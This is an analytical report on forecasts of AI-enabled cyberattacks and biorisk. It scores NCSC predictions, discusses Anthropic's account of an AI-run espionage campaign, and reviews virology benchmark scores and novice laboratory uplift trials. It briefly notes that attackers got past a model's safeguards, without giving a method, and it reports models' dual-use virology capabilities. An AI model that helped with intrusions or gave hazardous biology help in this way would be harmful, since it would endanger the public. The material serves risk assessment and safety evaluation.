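Anthropic had reported an earlier case, identified in June 2025, in which people directed the intrusions throughout. By September, in the larger campaign, the attackers mostly approved steps that the model had prepared. That is a striking change in three months, but two cases with different attackers, both seen by one company, can't establish a trend.

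In the summer of 2026, models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems during security tests. Martin reports that most of them used basic means, such as exposed login details. These incidents are evidence about initial access, the stage that the UK AI Security Institute's ranges had not properly tested. They show that models can get into some real systems that lack basic protections. They don't establish a success rate, which would require a count of the systems that the models tried and failed to enter.

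Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026. A public threat catalogue tags it with 37 groups, compared with one for the espionage report. The newer report covers AI misuse in general, so the count doesn't show how many of those groups broke into networks.

### The NCSC's forecasts to 2027

In May 2025, six months before Anthropic disclosed the campaign, the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast of how attackers would use AI. It warned that technical surprise was likely. The NCSC takes its probability words from a standard British government scale, which makes its forecasts unusually easy to score. On that scale, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

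| Forecast to 2027 | Wording | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of intrusions, mainly by improving existing methods | Highly likely | Methods stayed familiar, but no clear rise in volume |
| Attackers get better at exploiting known flaws, which brings more attacks on systems without the latest fixes | Almost certain | No matching rise in exploitation by November |
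| Skilled groups get better at finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Highly likely | Strong for defenders, little public evidence for attackers |
| Skilled groups use AI automation for evasion and scale | Highly likely | The 2025 campaign supports scale, but evasion is unclear |
| AI intrusion tools reach more states and other groups | Highly likely | Underground markets sell such tools |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Unclear |
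| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Models completed simulated attacks, but people approved key steps in the 2025 campaign |

The NCSC was right about attackers' methods. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen login details or social engineering. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four well-known ways. The forecasts of more attacks look weaker so far, but they could still come true.

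The last row is the hardest to score. The NCSC wrote that the "development" of fully automated advanced attacks was unlikely, and that skilled people would still need to be involved. If success in a test counts as development, the Zero Energy results nearly proved the forecast wrong, although the models effectively started with a foothold and no one was defending the network. If the forecast refers to attacks by real groups, the 2025 campaign supports it. Even a clear miss would not discredit the NCSC, because events with a probability of about 30% happen fairly often.

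In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. When that period ended, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could not establish whether AI had raised the overall scale of attacks. To score the forecast properly, someone would have to know how many attacks there would have been without AI. A forecast about something investigators can observe directly, such as how soon attackers first use a flaw after it is disclosed, would be easier to check.

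### The forecasts to 2028 and the December warning

In November 2026 the NCSC published new projections to 2028, in the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and its annual review. Its main forecasts from that year are:

- It is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028.
- It is "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028.
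- Attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports this forecast from a lecture that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave in June.
- AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but "unlikely" to change their goals fundamentally, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

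In 2025, the NCSC was almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027. The third forecast covers the same stage but gives a lower probability and a later date. Its test, exploiting flaws "at scale", is more demanding than exploiting them better, so the change does not mean that the NCSC had become less worried.

The other forecasts describe kinds of attack and attacker more than stages, and some will be hard to score. A single ransomware attack would fulfil the first, but "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that adapts by itself or one that criminals wrote with a chatbot's help. States try to hide their operations, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether China or Russia is using AI "routinely".

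Less than a month after the annual review, the Zero Energy results led the NCSC to issue a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic security standards. The agency added that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

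"Possible – perhaps likely" is much looser than the wording of the formal assessments, and nobody can score the judgement without a stated proportion. The NCSC's advice was more definite. It told organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and said that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date. That would include its own May 2025 assessment, which runs to 2027.

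The NCSC also expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection would help only if they responded in time. The expectation of detection fits Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra did much worse at evasion than at attacking networks.

### Record patching and no matching rise in attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. By September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks, which would be expected if AI has made it so much easier to find flaws and attack networks. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed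 more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Horne nevertheless warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

One explanation is delay, since criminals whose existing methods still work have little reason to learn new ones. Most incidents involve familiar methods, which suggests that many criminals are in this position. The NCSC's latest yearly figures may also be too early to show a change, because they end in August 2026, only about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. If delay is the main reason, attacks should rise even without further improvement in the models.

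Attackers may also lack access to the best models, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict who can use their models' strongest hacking abilities. The 2025 espionage group got past Claude's safeguards, but its sustained activity exposed it and Anthropic banned its accounts, so safeguards can shorten a campaign they fail to prevent. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models, which aren't subject to these controls, to reach comparable ability during 2027. If restricted access is what limits attacks, they should increase after open-weight models reach that level and change little before then.

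Criminals may now be limited by a step after the break-in, such as the money laundering in the Golden Gate Institute for AI's argument. If so, a gang may not bother to break into more networks, which would keep the number of intrusions down too. This explanation works less well for governments, which don't need a ransom. According to Computer Weekly, Horne said hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure. States have other limits, such as the number of analysts who can make use of stolen information. In the 2025 campaign, AI had already begun to sort some of that information.

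Faster defence could be offsetting some of the attackers' gains. Software makers may be finding and fixing flaws before attackers discover them. The British government has used AI to search its own networks, where one project found "hundreds of potential security issues". In its annual review, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, who own their networks and can change them. Chismon was less optimistic in September. He argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers, because a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad change to a live system can cause the disruption the defender wanted to prevent.

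The two views are compatible if AI helps software makers more than it helps their customers. A company can use AI to find and fix a flaw in its product, but the fix protects customers only once they install it. Martin reports that the NCSC found even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws for which a fix already exists. A record number of fixes could therefore protect organisations that update quickly and do little for the rest. If so, attacks should increasingly concentrate on organisations that are slow to update.

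A rise in AI-run espionage may have begun without anyone noticing. Spies try to stay hidden, victims don't always report attacks, and an investigator who finds a stolen password in use may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI used it. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers used its model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record of their requests.

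The official counts are also too small to show a modest increase. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin. If serious incidents happen independently at an average of 80 a year, chance will typically move the yearly count by about nine in either direction. If AI raised that average by 20%, to 96 a year, the change from one year's count to the next could still easily be due to chance. The absence of a visible rise is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet multiplied the number of serious attacks on the UK, but weak evidence that it has had no effect.

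## The expert forecast on virology troubleshooting

Biological attacks are far rarer than network intrusions, so forecasters have no yearly count of incidents to extrapolate from or check their predictions against. They rely more on expert judgement, and in the largest survey of that judgement, one predicted date was more than five years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute published the survey in 2025 and summarises it in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

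The participants were 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Each participant estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This is a written test of troubleshooting, which means working out why a laboratory experiment has failed and what to change.

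| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

The last row assumes AI companies stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden help, and the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Based on the median expert's figures, these measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. The institute's fuller description of the scenario also requires that the most advanced models not be open-weight.

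The two middle figures seem to be in the wrong order. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus would be a much greater change than passing a written test, yet the median estimate for it is lower. The difference may be noise, since each figure is the median of only 46 answers. But it suggests that the experts didn't derive their estimates from a consistent model of how knowledge leads to an attack, and that the fivefold increase for passing the test is a rough impression of its importance.

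### A threshold already crossed

Most experts thought AI would probably gain the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the best team on the virology test after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, to measure how well teams of virologists did on it. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thought it likely that AI had also reached a second level in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

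The median risk estimates fit the belief that this was far off. The scenarios assumed that AI reached each level in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster's 0.3% has to average over futures in which AI reaches the level by then and futures in which it does not. If *q* is the probability of reaching it and *r* is the risk in percent if AI falls short, then:

0.3 = 1.5*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can't be more than 0.2. Anyone who held both median estimates must have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the team by early 2026.

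Such a person should have raised the estimate to about 1.5% on learning of o3's result. A later survey suggests that few forecasters did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that, some months after o3's result came out, the institute asked 77 forecasters about a similar epidemic in 2028. Their median was again 0.3%. The two surveys asked different groups, and some people in the second may not have known about o3. Still, forecasters may give a test more weight before a model passes it than after one has passed and no epidemic has followed. If so, the 1.5% is a poor guide to what informed people now believe.

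### How the test works

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts, with almost six years of research experience on average, contributed more than 500 test questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, including 221 with an image. The test focuses on methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses and excludes material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

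Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. A person or model gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions SecureBio had matched to their specialisms. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

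The scoring is so strict that virologists could know their field well and still score 22%. Suppose a question has seven statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 89% per statement, it is about 44%, close to o3's score. A much smaller difference in knowledge could therefore double the total score, with the model wrong about one statement in nine and the expert about one in five.

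The virologists' low average also partly reflects disagreement among them. The official answers represent a consensus of a few experts, and SecureBio found that individuals were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected. SecureBio attributes the models' strong results to training data that contain the combined views of many specialists. The test did not let virologists consult colleagues, as they normally would after a failed experiment. Comparing AI with a team, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, is therefore closer to how laboratories work than comparing it with one person.

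### Scores up to late 2026

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist on the test. Google released it in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published results from the test. Later models have scored further above the median.

| Model | Year released | Score on the full test | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialisms | n/a | 22.1% | SecureBio |
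| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 2024 | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |

The two Anthropic scores come from *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview. The Sol figure is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Anthropic and SecureBio may have run the test differently, so a gap of three or four points between their results means little.

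The scores in the table rose by about ten points between October 2024 and April 2025, but by only ten to fourteen over the next year or so. AI may be improving more slowly at this skill, but scores may also be nearing the highest possible on this test. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answers, and nobody knows how many of these cases the models got wrong. If some official answers are wrong, a perfect virologist would score less than 100%.

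o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, and in April 2026 SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed all of them. Comparing models with human experts is therefore no longer informative, because any better model will also outperform them all. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on this work, Cai of SecureBio said that measuring ability beyond that of human experts would need new tools.

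Open-weight models have reached a similar level on part of the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts. These results aren't comparable with scores on the full test, because they leave out every question with an image. But they show that people can now download models that are much better than individual virologists at written troubleshooting. Even if the most advanced models stay closed, as the safeguards scenario requires, people can get this kind of advice from models that no company controls.

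### Why the forecasters were late

A forecast can be off by years because it starts from the wrong point, even if the forecaster is right about the speed of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best team would score 40% and that AI scores double every two years. A forecaster who thinks the best model scores 7% will expect it to match the team in five years, but if it already scores 34%, it would do so in about six months.

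The participants answered before SecureBio released its results in April 2025, so they had no published scores to start from. They also had to guess how well the best team would do, which nobody measured until after the survey. Someone who imagined a team of top virologists scoring 80% would have given a late date. SecureBio itself expected individual virologists to score higher than they did, so forecasters could easily have made the same mistake.

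Many experts also had little experience with the models. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part in its test whether a model that matched them would speed up their research, and almost all expected large gains. Yet all of them said they did not use language models in their work. These virologists came from a similar profession to the forecasters in the institute's survey, but were not the same people. Experts who never ask a model hard questions in their own field are unlikely to notice when it starts answering them well.

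The research available in 2024 may also have led forecasters to give late dates. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small groups to plan a biological attack as an exercise. Some groups had the internet and one of two language models, while others had only the internet. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Compared with the internet alone, scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other.

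OpenAI ran a trial the same year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet for written tasks about creating a biological threat. On ten-point scales, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it. The students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

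Both studies were too small to rule out a useful effect. Safeguards may also have hidden some of the effect in RAND's study, because its participants used public models that sometimes refused to help. OpenAI gave its experts a research version with fewer restrictions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found the evidence immature and often speculative. The studies also tested whether people wrote better plans, not whether a model could answer difficult questions about laboratory work. A reader who took "no significant uplift" to mean that AI was poor at biology would have placed the virology threshold too far in the future.

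Forecasters' slowness to update their beliefs is also a plausible cause, because other signs of rapid progress were public. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, show that models were mostly below expert level on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above it on most of them two years later. Forecasters who had followed those scores could have expected similar progress on a new, harder test. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, later found that the best score on the text-only virology questions had risen more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025, which is on average at least one doubling every 15 months.

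Superforecasters made the same mistake as the experts, although they have a record of revising their beliefs well. This suggests missing information more than stubbornness, but the two are hard to separate. Published scores might not have prevented the error, since respondents to Epoch AI's survey had them for Cybench and still underestimated progress.

Some participants may have doubted that a written test could measure a virologist's real skill. That doubt would justify a low estimate of the risk after AI passed the test, but not a late date for passing, because AI should pass an easy or unrealistic test sooner. Doubt could have caused the error only if participants answered a harder question than the one about a test score, such as when AI would be as useful as a virologist in the laboratory. The median expert also gave a risk estimate five times as high if AI passed, which someone who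 thought the test meaningless would not do.

### From the model's answers to a person's work

A model's score shows what it can do when given a complete, well-written question, but someone planning an attack would have to ask the right questions and recognise good answers. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a model's ability novices can use. They gave people without biology training difficult problems from eight sets of tasks, including the virology test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from 2025, including o3.

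The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses.

These gains are much larger than those in the RAND and OpenAI studies. The models were about two years newer, but the tasks also differed. Many of the questions in the 2026 study had a fixed correct answer that a model could supply directly, whereas participants in the earlier studies had to write plans. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better models.

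The study also had few participants relative to the number of answers it collected. Ten people without a science or engineering background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people who could program did the coding tasks, usually one each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, so those without it may have tried less hard.

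The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Some novices must have asked poor questions, rejected correct answers or chosen poorly between models. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps an untrained user, even when the whole task is on paper. The gap could also close without any improvement in the models, as people learn to use them better.

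People with training may lose less of the model's help. In 2026, Anthropic ran two planning trials as part of its assessment of Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for a virology task, which graders scored from zero to one. The average score was 0.37 with the internet alone and 0.64 with the model. According to *RSP Evaluations*, nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other, about a catastrophic scenario, the graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from AI and was likely to succeed.

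A rise from 0.37 to 0.64 is large, but partial scores are hard to translate into danger. If every part of a plan must work, someone who gets 64% of the parts right still fails, as does someone who gets 37% right. The higher score matters more if the planner could solve the remaining problems with more time, a better model or advice from a colleague, but the average doesn't show whether that is the case. Anthropic had become more worried by June, when it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

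### Whether a stage has fallen

*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, an AI Frontiers commentary (April 2025) by people who worked on the virology test, makes the strongest claim about what the test's results mean. It argues that the test is a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology. Only a few hundred people have trained at the top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. The commentary concludes that if AI gives all of them the same skills, a deliberate release becomes orders of magnitude more likely.

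That conclusion holds only if written advice can replace nearly everything a virologist can do. If advice removes only one obstacle, the others limit the gain, as in any attack chain. For a novice with a 10% chance of knowing how to solve the problems that come up, even perfect advice could make success at most ten times as likely. The experts in the institute's survey expected a smaller, fivefold increase, from 0.3% to 1.5%.

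Ho and Berg consider the virology test more informative than the other public biology tests they examined, because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. They still think low scores are more informative than high ones, since a model that fails is unlikely to help an amateur much, but passing doesn't mean it will help. No written test measures physical skill gained through practice or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg add that these objections aren't decisive, since many people already have access to laboratories and some kinds of tacit knowledge can be put into words.

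SecureBio partly accepts a related objection, that only someone with considerable expertise could ask such detailed questions. But it argues that manuals, tutorials and AI models can take a beginner as far as the problems likely to stop them, and that the test covers those problems. This is a reasonable account of how advice might help, but the test begins after somebody has noticed the problem and described it accurately, and ends before anyone follows the advice. Cai noted that the test covers only single exchanges, so it can't show whether a model would recover if its first suggestion failed.

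There is strong evidence that AI has overcome one obstacle, the shortage of people who can give expert written answers to virology questions. Models do this better than individual specialists, and anyone can download some of them. But troubleshooting advice only helps with the laboratory stage, and someone still has to do the work. Righetti's risk model depends on how many more science graduates could do that work with AI, which can't be inferred directly from a test score. In its review of 2025, SecureBio called the link between benchmark results and real-world risk an open question.

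The 77 forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey also predicted the result of a trial in which novices did physical laboratory work, and most expected AI to help far more than it did. Parry and colleagues found that virologists overestimated the novices' success the most. Anyone who had raised their forecast for this trial because experts underestimated AI on the virology test would have made a worse prediction.

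## Laboratory trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on biology, ran the trial that those 77 forecasters misjudged. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to test whether models that beat virologists on written tests could also help untrained people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest randomised trial of this question.

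### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, so blocked answers probably don't explain the results.

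All participants took a four-hour course on using AI and then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The five tasks together modelled the laboratory stage of making a virus, and three of them formed the core workflow. Participants received goals but no instructions, worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

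Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about 76% of the time.

Nearly everyone had expected AI to help. Parry and colleagues collected predictions before the results came in, and Active Site made its own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

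| Estimate | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both groups of novices, perhaps because people who have had a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

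The AI group looked slightly better on measures of partial progress. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered comparison.

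They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of these, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16. Either count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps of a task follow one another. A person who gets far along is counted again at each step, so a few early successes in one group can put it ahead on all the later steps.

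Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core workflow, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Even so, the result is strong evidence against a very large effect. If AI had given novices a 27% chance of finishing, as the median forecaster predicted, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes about once in a million trials.

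A doubling is much harder to exclude. If the true success rates were 4% without AI and 8% with it, the AI group would have fewer successes than the control group in about one trial in ten. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling.

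The result is more informative in percentage points. A rough calculation from the nine completions gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI of about −10 to +7 points. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had estimated what would happen if AI enabled another ten percent of science graduates to do the laboratory work. The trial makes a gain that large unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, at least within eight weeks.

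The low completion rate caused most of the uncertainty. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. They would need only about 40 per group with an easier workflow that 30% of the control group could finish, but that workflow would be a poorer model of the real task.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one process. The 6.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could make a virus. However, the time limit made the trial harder, since each participant had at most 156 hours and somebody determined to succeed could spend far longer.

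### A smaller pilot and the British results

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI finished, compared with one without it.

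If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 26% of the time. The paper reports that after a second attempt, four out of five people had succeeded with AI and three out of five without. The total without AI is inconsistent with the paper's description of one success in the control group on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. In a group of five, that difference of one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

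Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy to measure uplift well, since people without AI could mostly complete it. Staff had also helped participants who got stuck, which raised the success rate in both groups. The researchers argue that studies like theirs should concentrate on recording how AI helps or misleads its users rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and settings vary too much. That is sensible for a pilot, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how large the effect is, and detailed observation of ten people can't establish that.

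The UK AI Security Institute reported more positive findings in December 2025. Non-experts who used leading models to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. How much the success rate rose depends on the internet group's rate. If 10% of that group had written feasible instructions, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% of the AI group did, more than triple the rate. If 50% had, it would mean 82%, an increase of about two-thirds.

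The institute checked some model-written instructions in a laboratory and found that they worked. It reported that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Its report does not include the number of participants or the success rate of people without AI. Five of Active Site's participants succeeded at hard tasks without AI, so the fact that novices can succeed with a model's help is not, alone, evidence of uplift.

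Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use of AI and success on the one task where enough people succeeded to check. The two findings may come from different tasks or models. Neither is good evidence that using AI more causes people to succeed or fail, because a persistent person is likely to ask more questions and finish more work, whether or not the answers are good.

### Whether hands-on skill is the main barrier

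Romero-Severson and colleagues write that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, often stops untrained people in biology. The best support for this comes from comparing written and computer-based tests with laboratory work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used such tests, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Active Site's participants used models from the same period but showed no clear gain in completing the physical work. If AI gave them the knowledge and they still failed, the obstacle was presumably something else.

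Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on the idea of tacit knowledge and that this may create a false sense of security. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the scientist Michael Polanyi, who both wrote about knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. Brent and McKelvey argue that "tacit knowledge" is a label for several different abilities, and that a model can describe much of what each one requires. They also argue that once somebody has put know-how into words, it is no longer tacit, and a model can pass it on to anyone.

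Their evidence consists of conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance. This helps establish whether the advice exists, but not whether a novice could get it, recognise it as correct and carry it out. Active Site tested all three abilities together, with newer models, and most participants failed.

Hands-on skill can't be an absolute barrier, though, because five people in the trial completed the core workflow with no teacher and no AI. Hong and colleagues had also expected one task to be difficult because it relied on tacit knowledge, but they note that novices found it much easier than predicted.

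In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND. They read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. One part of the workflow required participants to make some choices at a computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. The reanalysis counted 29, based on what people used in their last attempt.

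Twelve people completed that part, so the success rate for the physical work is 21% out of 56 people but 41% out of 29. Many failures that had looked like poor manual skill could therefore have begun with bad advice. The 41% may overstate the rate for everyone, because the people who noticed or avoided the models' mistakes may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the physical work anyway.

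This weakens the claim that the bottleneck had moved from knowledge to execution by mid-2025. Models could answer an expert's well-written question, but novices were not reliably getting correct answers to their own. The written results hint at the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped on every task except long-form virology, where people scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. That task required keeping a long piece of work free of mistakes, which is different from finding the right answer to a single question.

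Forecasts depend on why the novices failed. If wrong advice caused much of the failure, novices could improve quickly as models make fewer mistakes. More accurate text would help less if the main obstacle was manual skill, and progress would then depend more on practice and teaching. Existing evidence suggests that both contributed, but nobody has yet measured how much each did.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

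Critics of the trial object that novices are the wrong group to watch. People with a few years of training can ask better questions, spot bad answers and act on good ones, so if AI is going to make anyone dangerous, it should be them first. On this view, by the time a trial shows a large effect on complete beginners, it will be too late to serve as a warning.

Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI's 2024 trial measured larger gains for biologists with doctorates than for students, though none was statistically significant. Sandberg and Nelson's model also suggests that when an attack has many steps, the most likely attacker is a capable one. In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more from AI. But they had excluded anyone with substantial laboratory experience, so this result can't show how trained people would have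 done.

One reply is that trained people have less room to improve, since a specialist who already succeeds 60% of the time can't double that rate. There are also many more novices. If 1,000 trained people tried, each with a 40% chance of success, about 400 would succeed, while 100,000 novices with a 0.1% chance each would produce about 100 successes. AI that raised the trained people's chances to 60% would add about 200 successes. The same AI might add only 40 among the novices if it raised their chances to 0.14%, or 400 if it raised them to 0.5%. Which group deserves more attention depends on how much AI helps each, and researchers have so far measured this in the laboratory only for novices.

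The forecasters' answers imply that novices and people who already have the skills both contribute to the risk. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a fivefold gain for novices multiplied only the novices' part of the risk, that part would be about 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points. The rest would come from people who already have the skills and from laboratory accidents, which the question also covered. This is a rough inference from median answers, and some forecasters may have assumed that an AI able to help novices that much would also help trained people.

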